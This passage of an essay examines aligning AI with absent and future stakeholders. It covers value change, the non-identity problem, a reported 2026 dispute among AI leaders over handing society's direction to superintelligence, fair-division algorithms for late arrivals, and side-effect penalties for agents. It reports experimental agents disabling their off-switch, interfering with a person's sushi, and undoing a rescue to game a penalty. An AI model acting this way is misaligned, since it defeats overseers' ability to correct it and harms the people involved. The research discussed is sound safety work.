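The philosopher L. A. Paul studies this problem in individual lives. Someone who has never had a child can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, and becoming a parent may change what they care about. Paul concludes that they can't make the choice the usual way, by estimating how much they would value each outcome. A society deciding whether to live alongside very capable AI may be in the same position. People could say little in advance about how they would value such a life, and by the time they had experienced it, it would already have changed them.

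Richard Pettigrew, also a philosopher, thinks people can still choose rationally by weighing the values of their past, present and future selves, much as a group weighs the values of its members. Suppose a newcomer to the city rates the open rule 10 points worse than the consent rule, but after living with it for a year would rate it 6 points better. If only these two selves count, the open rule scores higher when the later self gets more than 62.5% of the weight.

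The calculation makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose the weight. Also, the self who likes the open rule will exist only if the city adopts it. After a year under the consent rule, the same person might still rate the open rule 10 points worse. People would then approve of whichever rule they had lived with. AI systems could strengthen this effect. In one simulation, users' values drifted along with their assistants'.

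Derek Parfit's non-identity problem arises because some choices determine who will exist. A large policy changes when people meet and conceive, so after a few generations everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without it. Suppose one generation uses up most of its natural resources. If it had conserved them, later people would have been richer, but they would have been different people. So as long as the descendants who do exist have lives worth living, the policy does not seem to have made any of them worse off.

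The city's rule can have the same effect. If the assistant tells a woman that her mother has an inherited disease, she may wait several years to have a child. That child would not have existed without the disclosure. When he grows up, he may be glad the assistant told her, but this is poor evidence that the rule was good, because almost anyone can be glad of whatever led to their birth.

Parfit thought it would be worse if the people who came to exist had worse lives than those who could have existed instead, so he did not conclude that people may treat the future as they like. Mogensen thinks the non-identity problem may still weaken the duty to improve the distant future, even if an enormous amount of value is at stake.

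The complaint against lock-in seems to hold regardless of who else might have been born. A woman born under a constitution that nobody can amend can object that she has no say in it now, without claiming that she would have been better off without it.

People can also exploit these effects deliberately. Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's combined values so that the resulting decision suits the person acting. Designers of an AI system can ask loaded questions, or count only the views of people who agree with them. Others can change the population instead. Governments have forcibly sterilised people to shrink some groups and encouraged births to preserve a majority.

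Past violence also affects how much weight different values receive, even if nobody intended it to. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, and that without genocide they would make up a much larger share of humanity. An AI system that combines the values of everyone alive today therefore gives those concerns less weight than they would otherwise have had.

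Not all manipulation in this sense is bad, since it includes teaching ethics to students. Society's combined values can't be used to decide which kinds are acceptable, because manipulation changes those values. Baum points out that if only living adults have standing, killing opponents does not count as a fault in the procedure, because the dead no longer have views to include. Designers need some other moral standard for judging how people came to hold their values.

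### When later approval can justify an earlier commitment

Parents who send a reluctant child to school expect her to thank them later, and this expectation seems to justify some of the pressure. Her thanks would count for little if going to school simply made people approve of it. But adults who didn't go to school as children often wish they had, so schooling can't have produced all of the approval.

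The city could look for the same pattern by running the open rule at some clinics and the consent rule at others for a year, then asking patients at both which rule they prefer. If patients at the consent clinics also preferred the open rule, that would be evidence in its favour. If patients mostly preferred the rule their own clinic used, the designers would have learned mainly that people adapt. They would also need to trace patients who had left the city because of their clinic's rule, since surveying only those who stayed would overstate support for it.

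Even sincere approval on both sides shows only that the choice turned out well, not that the designers were entitled to make it for others. Parents have a further justification for teaching a child to read, because the child cannot wait until adulthood to decide whether to learn. When a decision can wait, expected approval is a much weaker excuse for not asking. It also doesn't help people who never come to approve, such as a patient whose secret was revealed under the open rule, even if nine in ten patients are glad of the rule after a year.

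### The November 2026 dispute over a handover

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about a "handover", the most far-reaching commitment of this kind. In a handover, humanity survives but entrusts its direction to a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reported from San Francisco that many people there saw a handover as one of the better outcomes. One of them, the essayist Scott Alexander, wrote that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction", and humanity's too.

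Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had attacked the idea in an October lecture at Harvard. He said the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that AI would take over running institutions, though he did not think everyone welcomed it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that he attributed the consensus to a shared "intuition that it is inevitable" and told the audience, "I despise the silent consensus." When he published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he added that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

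Other senior executives joined in during November. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for giving up all future agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

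Neither man named Anthropic, but the news site Axios did on November 25. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who described a common view inside the company that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

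Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but said his view of letting AI complete particular tasks was "mixed". His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

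Altman, like Amodei, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month. On November 30, he and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports AI handoverism. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) considered it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

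Amodei's private beliefs may matter less than whether the companies have another plan, and Mowshowitz argues that none of them does. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

### A handover on behalf of absent people

Mills describes a serious argument from supporters of handing control to AI: once it can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, withholding control becomes irrational or even unethical. The people who would die while control is withheld also have interests, and some of them are not yet born.

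But a handover would commit everyone who comes later to a decision they could not take part in. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in. A worldwide vote would provide the consent of people alive now, but not of their grandchildren, who might have no way to withdraw the consent that others gave for them. Alexander's condition that people be satisfied that the AI is aligned has the same gap, because only the people alive at the time would check.

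Even if nearly all the people born after a handover of government to an AI said they were content, their answers would be weak evidence that the handover had been right. They would have known no other life, and the AI would probably have influenced their schooling and much of what they read. There would also be no other human population still governing itself to compare them with.

If people kept control for now, they could still hand it over later, but they might be unable to take it back from a much more capable system. This favours waiting, unless people are likely to destroy themselves first, which is roughly what Soares fears. Even then, his reasoning supports giving an AI only the powers it needs to prevent the disaster, and only for as long as the danger lasts.

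Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance helps, but it does not separate reversible decisions from irreversible ones. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics anymore. Companies and governments could reach that point by automating one task after another, without anyone deciding to give up control. A city that lets AI drive its ambulances can return to human drivers while enough residents still know how to drive. If nobody learns for a generation, the city would first have to find instructors and train new drivers.

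## Mathematical models of late arrivals

Leaving a decision to later people is of little use if earlier people have already used up all the resources it needs. A council that spends its whole consultation budget this year can't consult the residents who arrive next year. Computer scientists have worked out how much to hold back in such cases, mainly because data centre operators have the same problem. Their users arrive one at a time, and they have to divide processors and memory before they know what later users will need.

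### A share for every expected group

Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2014), in *No Agent Left Behind*, modelled an operator who expects *n* users, who arrive one at a time and never leave. The operator knows *n* from the start but learns what each user needs only when that user arrives. The operator can increase a user's share later but can never reduce it. A university computing cluster can work this way, because the university knows how many professors are entitled to use it and may commit machines to long projects.

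Suppose the city buys a fixed stock of computing time to adapt the assistant to each group's language and customs. It expects ten groups and promises each at least a tenth of the stock. When group D arrives, four of the ten are present, and the city can have handed out at most 40%. If it had given them 46%, the remaining 54% would leave only 9% for each of the six later groups. At least 60% of the computing time therefore stays idle, even though the four groups present could use it. In general, when *k* of the *n* expected groups have arrived, the operator can have handed out at most *k*/*n* of each resource.

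With several resources, the cap can turn out stricter than necessary, because the city can't rule out that all six later groups will need mainly the same one. If they turn out to need very little of it, the city could have been more generous with it.

### Full use against equal treatment

If there is only one resource, the city can give each group a tenth when it arrives. When groups need several resources in different proportions, two reasonable requirements conflict. Envy-freeness means that no group would prefer another group's share to its own. Dynamic Pareto optimality means that at step *k*, when the city may hand out up to *k*/*n* of each resource, no other division among the groups present would make one of them better off and none worse off. This requires at least one resource to have reached its *k*/*n* limit, since otherwise every group present could have a little more.

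Kash and colleagues prove the conflict with a small example. Suppose the city expects three groups, A, B and C, and has two resources, computing time and interviewers' hours. A needs 1% of the interviewers' hours for every 9% of the computing time it uses. B needs the reverse. Once A and B have arrived, full use requires the city to have handed out two thirds of at least one resource.

Suppose that A and B each had less than 60% of the resource they mainly need. A would then use less than 60% of the computing time and B less than a ninth of 60%, for a total of less than two thirds. The same holds for interviewers' hours, so neither resource would have reached its limit. At least one group, say A, must therefore have 60% or more of its main resource. If C then arrives with the same needs as A, at most 40% of the computing time is left, and C envies A. If the city had known that C would resemble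 A, it could have favoured B until C arrived.

The paper offers two mechanisms, each of which relaxes one of the demands. One of them, dynamic dominant resource fairness (DRF), keeps the demand for full use of resources. At each arrival, it gives more to the groups with the smallest share of the resource they need most, until some resource reaches its limit. A newcomer may envy an earlier group, but only if that group has received nothing since the newcomer came.

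Cautious LP (for "linear program") keeps envy-freeness but leaves more resources idle. It hands out only as much as will still let it prevent all envy later, whatever the remaining groups need. Those needs could vary in infinitely many ways, but Kash and colleagues show that it is enough to check the cases in which all later groups have the same needs as one group already present.

In the example, Dynamic DRF gives A and B each 60% of their main resource and leaves C with 33%. Cautious LP gives each of them 47%, but it leaves 47% of each resource unused while the city waits for C, compared with 33% under Dynamic DRF.

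Kash and colleagues start from the intuition that whoever arrives first should have some priority. This is sensible for a queue of computing jobs, but much harder to justify to people who came late because they had not been born. For them, Cautious LP seems the better model, and it may sacrifice little benefit overall. In simulations based on seven hours of work on a Google cluster, Cautious LP and Dynamic DRF produced almost the same total benefit. The worst-off user did better under Dynamic DRF while few users had arrived, and better under Cautious LP at the end, so early users bore the loss from caution.

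A more recent approach allows small violations of every condition. In *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand*, Jiang, El Husseini and colleagues (2026) used records from Alibaba and Microsoft Azure data centres to train a neural network to set how much each newcomer gets. The conflict also appeared in practice, as trained versions with less envy generally fell further short of full use, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.80. At similar levels of fairness, the network met considerably more of the users' demand than the older mechanisms did.

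But it guarantees nothing to any particular user, and it still requires knowing how many will arrive. Its predictions are also based on past users, so it would probably work worst for a group unlike any of them. That is a serious drawback if the reserve is meant to protect people whose needs nobody can predict.

### Cutting existing shares instead

The 60% sits idle because nothing is ever taken back. Vardi, Psomas and Friedman (2022), in *Dynamic Fair Resource Division*, let the operator cut a limited number of existing shares at each arrival. They limit the cuts because each one interrupts somebody's work. Their model has one resource, and users can leave as well as arrive. They judge a method by its fairness ratio, which is the lowest value over time of the smallest share divided by an equal share at that moment.

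Suppose three users will arrive and the operator may cut one share at each arrival. An obvious method is to halve the largest share each time. The first two users then have 1/2 each, and the third takes half of one share, which leaves 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. An equal share would be 1/3, so the fairness ratio is 3/4.

The operator can improve on this by dividing the resource unequally while there are two users. Call the smaller share *s*, so that the larger is 1 − *s*. When the third user arrives, the operator splits the larger share in half, and the smallest share becomes (1 − *s*)/2. The ratio is 2*s* with two users and 3(1 − *s*)/2 with three. A larger *s* raises one and lowers the other, so the best choice makes them equal:

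$$2s = \frac{3(1-s)}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{3}{7}$$

The shares are 4/7 and 3/7 with two users, and 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7 with three. The fairness ratio is 6/7 in both cases, and no method that makes one cut per arrival can achieve a higher ratio in both.

For longer sequences, the best method gives each newcomer a fixed fraction of an equal share and cuts the largest existing shares down to the same amount. The table shows the ratios it achieves.

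| Cuts the operator may make | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|
| None, with a million users | 0.07 |
| None, with ten users | 0.34 |
| One per 20,000 arrivals | about 0.10 |
| One per arrival | 0.721 |
| Five per arrival | 0.914 |

The last two figures hold for any number of users. The figure for one cut per 20,000 arrivals is the long-run value, and the ratio may be slightly lower early on, but not below 0.09. Without any cuts, the best ratio for *n* users is 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), which falls towards zero as *n* grows.

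*Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* (2017), an earlier paper on the same model, found that fairness declines only with the logarithm of the time between cuts. Going from one cut per 20,000 arrivals to one per 400 million would halve the fairness ratio. The same paper reports that the problem becomes computationally intractable in general when users need several resources in different combinations, even if the operator knows all their needs in advance.

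Vardi and colleagues also show when an operator needs a reserve. If it can cut at least one share at every arrival, it can hand out everything and still reach the best possible ratio. But if it has handed out everything and can't cut any share when someone arrives, that person gets nothing. A reserve substitutes for the ability to take resources back, so if the city can shorten the groups' computing contracts, it has little reason to leave 60% of the machines idle.

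The two models also use different standards of fairness, which partly explains why the reserve looks so wasteful in one of them. Under the reserve rule, the first of ten groups to arrive holds 10%, while an equal split among those present would give it everything, so its fairness ratio is 0.1. The rule protects the promise to the tenth group, while the ratio measures how well the people present are doing at the time.

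### Seats on a committee

Committee seats can't be divided, so committees need a different kind of rule. *Online Approval Committee Elections* (Do, Hervouin and colleagues, 2022) studies a committee whose candidates appear one at a time. Voters say whether they approve of each candidate, and the committee must immediately and permanently accept or reject that candidate.

The Greedy Budgeting Rule gives every voter one dollar. If 100 residents are filling five seats, each seat costs 20 dollars, and a candidate is elected if the voters who approve of them have at least 20 dollars left in total. A bloc of 40 residents who agree on at least two candidates is guaranteed two seats for candidates that some of its members approve of. If it had only one, it would have spent at most 20 dollars and could still buy a seat for the next candidate its members agreed on. This holds even if the other 60 residents'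 favourites all appear first, because their 60 dollars can buy only three seats.

The bloc can save its unspent money for candidates who have not appeared yet, but all 100 voters are there from the start. Members of group D who haven't moved to the city have no dollars, so the rule does nothing for late voters. The city could set money aside for them, but it would then have to keep some seats empty until they came to spend it.

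Filling seats early can also waste them. Do and colleagues describe an election with as many seats as voters, in which each early candidate has a different voter as their only supporter. Candidates whom everybody approves of arrive after the committee is full, so each voter gets one representative instead of a whole committee of them. A rule that decides on the spot can guarantee that at least one member of a bloc approves of as many committee members as the bloc is owed, but it must require the bloc to be larger by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* for *k* seats. No such rule can do substantially better when there are many seats.

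*Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat, 2025) lets the committee change after the election. Voters revise their approvals one at a time, and the committee has to remain proportional after each revision while replacing as few members as possible. Some rules do very badly at this. Under one well-known proportional rule, the entire committee can be replaced because a single voter approves of one more candidate.

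Adding a controlled amount of chance to the selection ensures that a small change in the votes makes only a small change in each possible committee's odds of being chosen. The bound on the expected number of replacements per revision is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, but it grows with the fourth power of the number of seats. A large city electing a small panel could therefore add new voters one by one with few replacements, if it treats each new voter as having previously cast a blank ballot.

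The bound assumes that voters' revisions do not depend on who is on the committee. That assumption is doubtful for an assistant's disclosure panel, because residents may come to favour whichever rule they have lived with.

### Taking turns

A series of decisions can sometimes satisfy everyone when a single decision can't. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) calls this "temporal pluralism", where an AI system acts on different stakeholders' values at different times. In the paper's example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, the evaluation multiplies together how often each friend has had their preferred kind of restaurant. This penalises neglect, because a single zero makes the product zero.

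The list of friends is fixed, so a sixth friend who joined after thirty dinners would be hard to account for. If the evaluation counted that friend from the beginning, every plan would score zero. If it counted them only from the day they joined, someone would have to decide whether they were owed anything for the dinners they missed. The method doesn't include a rule for deciding this, although late stakeholders raise the same question.

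*Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) begins with an example from AI training. For each prompt, annotators rank a language model's possible responses, and developers pick one to train on. Suppose half the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. If developers always pick the most popular response, the model learns only to be concise. Over twelve prompts, a proportional rule would pick six concise responses, four detailed ones and two cautious ones.

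That division is easy when the developers know there will be twelve prompts. The paper proves that not knowing the end date can make fairness impossible. Suppose four groups of equal size vote once a year on the assistant's tone. Each group has its own favourite, and all four share a compromise as their second choice.

If there are only two annual votes, at least two of the four groups will never get their favourite. Together they make up half the electorate, which entitles them to one of the two years, so the compromise has to win once. If there are four votes, each group is entitled to its favourite once, which leaves no year for the compromise. The first two years look the same in both cases, so a rule that doesn't take into account when the voting will end must fail in one case or the other.

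When the number of votes is known in advance, but not how anyone will vote, a rule can protect groups that agree every time. Even without an end date, a rule can protect groups whose members all rank the same set of options above everything else. The pairs in the example don't qualify, because they share only a second choice.

Groups that form partway through are harder to protect, and late arrivals often form such groups. In another of the paper's constructions, eight pairs of voters are each owed one of eight votes. After four votes, the four pairs who have had their turn change their minds and come to agree with one another. In each of those pairs, the rule had chosen one member's exact favourite over the other's. The four voters whose favourites lost now form a group large enough to be owed a vote, but the four remaining votes are already owed to the pairs still waiting. Knowing the end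 date doesn't help, because protecting the new group would have required predicting the change of mind when the early winners were picked.

Having voters take turns choosing is a crude method, but it comes surprisingly close to proportionality. It requires no end date and no information about later preferences. With ten voters and fifteen votes, no group ends up more than two votes short of its proportional share, and Hazon and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller shortfall under their strictest standard. With twenty votes there is no shortfall. Taking turns seems good enough for decisions that recur often and do little lasting harm.

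### How many are coming, and who keeps their share

The reserve rule depends on knowing how many groups to expect. If the city plans for ten and only five come, half of its computing time goes unused. If it plans for five and ten come, the last five get nothing. Without knowing the total, it could give each newcomer half of what is left, but the tenth group would receive only a tenth of one per cent. Cutting shares works much better, because with one cut per arrival the operator can keep the fairness ratio at 0.721 without knowing how many users will come.

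The models also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as one group. If every group gets an equal share, group A can get two shares by registering as two groups. Kash and colleagues designed their mechanisms so that users gain nothing by lying about what they need, but the mechanisms can't detect whether two users are the same user. Making each group's share proportional to its membership would prevent this, but it would leave small groups with very little.

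A fixed reserve doesn't work if there is no last group. If the 8 billion people alive today expected 8 trillion successors and held back an equal share for each, they could use only about 0.1% of what they had. With no limit on the number of successors, everybody's share would shrink towards zero, including the shares the rule was supposed to protect. Cutting existing shares doesn't solve this, because they would already be close to zero.

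The problem is less severe than it sounds because many of the things worth sharing are renewed. The city can't save processor hours for 2050 by switching its machines off today, and it can buy new machines in 2050. Voters get a new vote at every election. In these cases, later people need a fair share of what exists in their own time and the power to claim it. The case for a reserve is stronger for things that people can use only once, such as a fund of money or a lifetime seat.

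Even a sensible reserve needs a trustee to protect it. If the four groups present divided the idle computing time among themselves, each group's share would rise from 10% to 25%. All four therefore have an interest in taking the reserve, and the six groups who would lose are not there to object. In the mathematical model, the mechanism doesn't hand the reserve out, but in the city a trustee would have to refuse requests from the people who appointed them and decide when a new group qualified for its share.

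The city could lend out the idle time on short leases. This avoids waste and makes the reserve more like a revisable decision. It also makes the trustee's job harder, because by the time the fifth group arrives, the other four will have built services that depend on the borrowed time.

### Which alignment choices fit the models

Computing time fits best, since the city can divide it finely and end a lease with little lasting damage. The same goes for money to translate the assistant, test it on a group's questions or interview the group's members.

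Votes fit these models well in one respect. When a fourth group gets an equal vote, each of the other three goes from a third of the votes to a quarter, and nobody has to renegotiate each share. The limit on cuts in Vardi and colleagues' model therefore hardly matters here, but the present voters may refuse to admit the newcomers.

Holding votes in reserve is less straightforward, because an empty seat has no effect unless the voting rules count it. Suppose groups A, B and C sit on a panel with a fourth seat left empty. If a majority of those present decides, the open rule still beats the consent rule by two votes to one. If a decision needs a majority of all four seats, which is three votes, the open rule fails. The alternatives fail too, because each of the original votes was also two to one. The empty seat therefore acts as a veto, and the assistant keeps doing whatever it did before.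 The city could require the higher majority only for decisions it can't reverse, and let the groups present settle everything else. Or it could have someone, perhaps an artificial delegate, vote on behalf of the absent group.

Reserving weight in a training objective for groups that arrive later has no effect by itself. Suppose the designers train the assistant to maximise a weighted sum of the groups' satisfaction, giving each of the four groups present a weight of 0.1 and leaving 0.6 unassigned. The assistant will behave as if each group had a weight of 0.25, because multiplying every term by the same number doesn't change which answer scores highest. The unassigned weight matters only if the designers attach it to something, such as an estimate of what later groups will want or a bonus for actions that keep options open. They can also change the weights when a group arrives, but they must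 then retrain the model.

The disclosure rule hardly fits this kind of model, because a diagnosis can't be divided. Kash and colleagues report that when users can't use part of a task, full use conflicts with even the weakest form of envy-freeness they consider. Taking turns also fails. If the assistant followed the consent rule for nine weeks and the open rule in the tenth, a daughter could wait until the tenth week to ask about her father's diagnosis. That disclosure couldn't be undone, so the open rule would have nearly its full effect while applying only a tenth of the time.

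## Experiments with artificial agents that keep later goals attainable

The city can't divide a diagnosis or save part of it for later arrivals, but it might build an assistant that avoids using up options. Computer scientists have tested versions of this idea since at least 2018, mostly with simple agents that move around small grids. An agent here is a program that chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, it learns to choose the ones that bring the most reward, a number its designers define. Designers rarely capture everything they care about in that number, and the agent may do something irreversible before they correct it.

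*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) analyses an agent that starts with an imperfect reward and learns its true goal later. It shows that the agent does best by trading off the imperfect reward against its ability to carry out a range of possible future tasks. This resembles the reasoning behind quasi-option value, but the agent needs a way to measure that ability before it knows the goal.

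### Penalising changes in what the agent can achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed giving the agent a set of auxiliary goals alongside its main reward R. The agent doesn't pursue these goals. For each one, it learns Qᵢ(s, a), the reward it could expect under that goal if it took action a in situation s and then did its best. It compares every action with doing nothing, written ∅:

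$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal. The denominator is the agent's total ability to achieve those goals if it does nothing, so the penalty is a proportion. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

Take a grid with two rows and three columns. A robot in the top-left square earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top-right square, and a vase stands between them. The robot can go straight across in two moves and break the vase, or take four moves along the bottom row. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to stand in the bottom-right square while the vase is whole, and the other is to stand in the bottom-left square, whatever has happened to the vase. A goal that takes *n* moves is worth 0.99ⁿ, and an impossible goal is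 worth 0. With λ at 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, the first move has these effects:

| First move | Bottom right, vase whole | Bottom left | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.961 | 0.980 | 0 |
| Right, through the vase | 0 | 0.970 | 0.335 |
| Down | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.007 |

Each later move on either route lowers the robot's score by about 0.007, and the detour's two-move delay in reaching the reward lowers it by another 0.02. In total, the detour lowers the score by about 0.05 and the direct route by 0.34, so the robot takes the detour without the designers having to list breaking the vase as a mistake.

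The experiments used random auxiliary goals, created by giving every possible situation a random score, and the agent still behaved cautiously. In one test, five such goals were enough. Turner and colleagues explain this by saying that one change can make many goals harder to achieve, since a broken machine or a trapped crate interferes with almost any goal that involves it.

The experiments compared an agent designed to keep later goals attainable with an ordinary agent and with one using relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent only for losing access to situations it could have reached if it had never acted.

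| What the agent should do | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid wedging a crate in a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Avoid bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Leave its off-switch working | fails | fails | passes |
| Rescue a vase and leave it safe | passes | fails | passes |
| Let a moving pallet reach a person | passes | passes | passes |

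The off-switch test is the most relevant for designers who expect to correct an agent's values later. An agent gains abilities by disabling the switch, so a method that penalises only losses does not discourage it from doing so. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well. However, the agent that passed the test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned only by trial and error disabled the switch.

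In the vase test, the agent was rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Relative reachability kept penalising the agent afterwards because the vase would have fallen off the belt if the agent had never acted, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back. Attainable utility preservation avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, ran experiments in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Across four tasks, a single random auxiliary goal led the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects.

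### Future tasks and a plate of sushi

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the thought that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else afterwards. When the current task ends, the agent receives a bonus for how easily it could carry out a randomly drawn future task, with small instalments along the way:

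$$\text{bonus}(s) = \beta \sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{N_i(s)}$$

Here F(i) is the probability of task *i*, Nᵢ(s) is the number of moves the task would take from situation *s*, γ is slightly below 1, and β is the weight on future tasks.

An older approach rewarded the agent for being able to return to its starting point. This fails when the task requires an irreversible step. A cook who has to break eggs for an omelette can't return to the starting point, so this reward gives no further reason to avoid setting fire to the kitchen. The future-task bonus would still fall if the kitchen burned, because a fire rules out many more tasks than a broken egg does.

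But the bonus for keeping later goals attainable also gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. The agent takes the sushi off the belt because no future task can use the dish once it has been eaten. A health assistant with the same bonus might obstruct a father who was about to tell his daughter about his illness, because he could no longer keep it secret once she knew.

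Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive with a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent works out the situation *s′* that the world would be in if it had followed the baseline from the start. In a world without chance events, each future task then contributes only the smaller of two values:

$$\min\left(\gamma^{N_i(s)},\ \gamma^{N_i(s')}\right)$$

If the agent had done nothing, the person would have eaten the sushi, so the second value is 0 for every task that needs the sushi, and the agent gains nothing by saving it. A vase would have stayed whole by default, so breaking it still lowers the bonus. Krakovna and colleagues proved that when nothing happens by chance, no behaviour earns a larger bonus than the baseline, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to interfere.

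The table gives the average number of side effects per run or, for the sushi test, of interferences with the sushi. In the coin puzzles, the agent collects coins and should avoid pushing boxes to places where it can't retrieve them.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-coin puzzle | Three-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
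| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not computed |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not computed |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximated | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the three-coin puzzle. The approximation, which uses a small neural network, could handle it but still caused about one side effect per run.

The baseline also has a drawback for absent stakeholders. It protects the diner by excluding every task that the diner would have made impossible. If the city's present residents are about to use up something that group D will need, the agent has no reason to save any of it. Krakovna and colleagues accept a possibly bad default outcome because the agent did not cause it. That is reasonable for a robot in a restaurant, but much harder to accept for anyone concerned with what the present generation leaves behind.

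Researchers also disagree about when the comparison should start. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the agent compares its actions with doing nothing from the present moment, as Turner and colleagues recommend, then once the door is open, the vase breaks by default and the agent has no incentive to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare with a world in which the agent never opened the door. In the city, the choice of starting point would affect whether an assistant that had already told a daughter the diagnosis had any reason to ask her to keep it to herself.

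### Considerate agents

Both methods measure what the agent itself can achieve. A robot that locked a vase in a cupboard and kept the only key would preserve its own options but prevent anyone else from using the vase.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead rewarded an agent for the prospects it leaves to others. When the agent finishes in situation *s′*, its last reward is:

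$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

The agent's own reward is r₁. Each V describes how well someone acting later could expect to do from *s′*, and P(V) is the probability that this description is correct. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects, respectively. The agent needs no information about who will come, how many there will be or what they will be able to do, so this setup is the closest match to absent stakeholders.

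The main test was a small world in which agents build boxes in a factory with a single key. When two agents worked in turn and the first had α₂ set to zero, it left with the key and the second could not finish. With every positive α₂ tested, the first agent returned the key. At high values, it also carried extra wood to the factory for the second agent, which took the first agent at least as much effort as it saved the second.

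A version with both agents working at the same time gave exact thresholds:

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it will return the key even if it gives the second agent's points very little weight. If that weight is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which only moves 8 points from the first agent to the second. So designers don't need to know exactly how much weight later people deserve when those people can gain a great deal and others lose little.

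These agents need information about what later people might want. Alamdari and colleagues did not try to solve the problem of obtaining it, though they suggested observation, simulation or crowdsourcing as sources. Interviews could supply some of the probabilities for group D, but the probabilities for people born a century from now would be guesses. The agent also receives its bonus or penalty only when it finishes, so it may gain by never finishing if it expects a penalty.

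### Empowerment and language models

More recent work has tried to avoid guessing what people want by using empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions determine what happens next. In the simplest case, someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They picked stretches of existing programs that a language model could easily predict, and trained the assistant to write those stretches and then stop. The programmer could skip the routine parts and make the next real decision.

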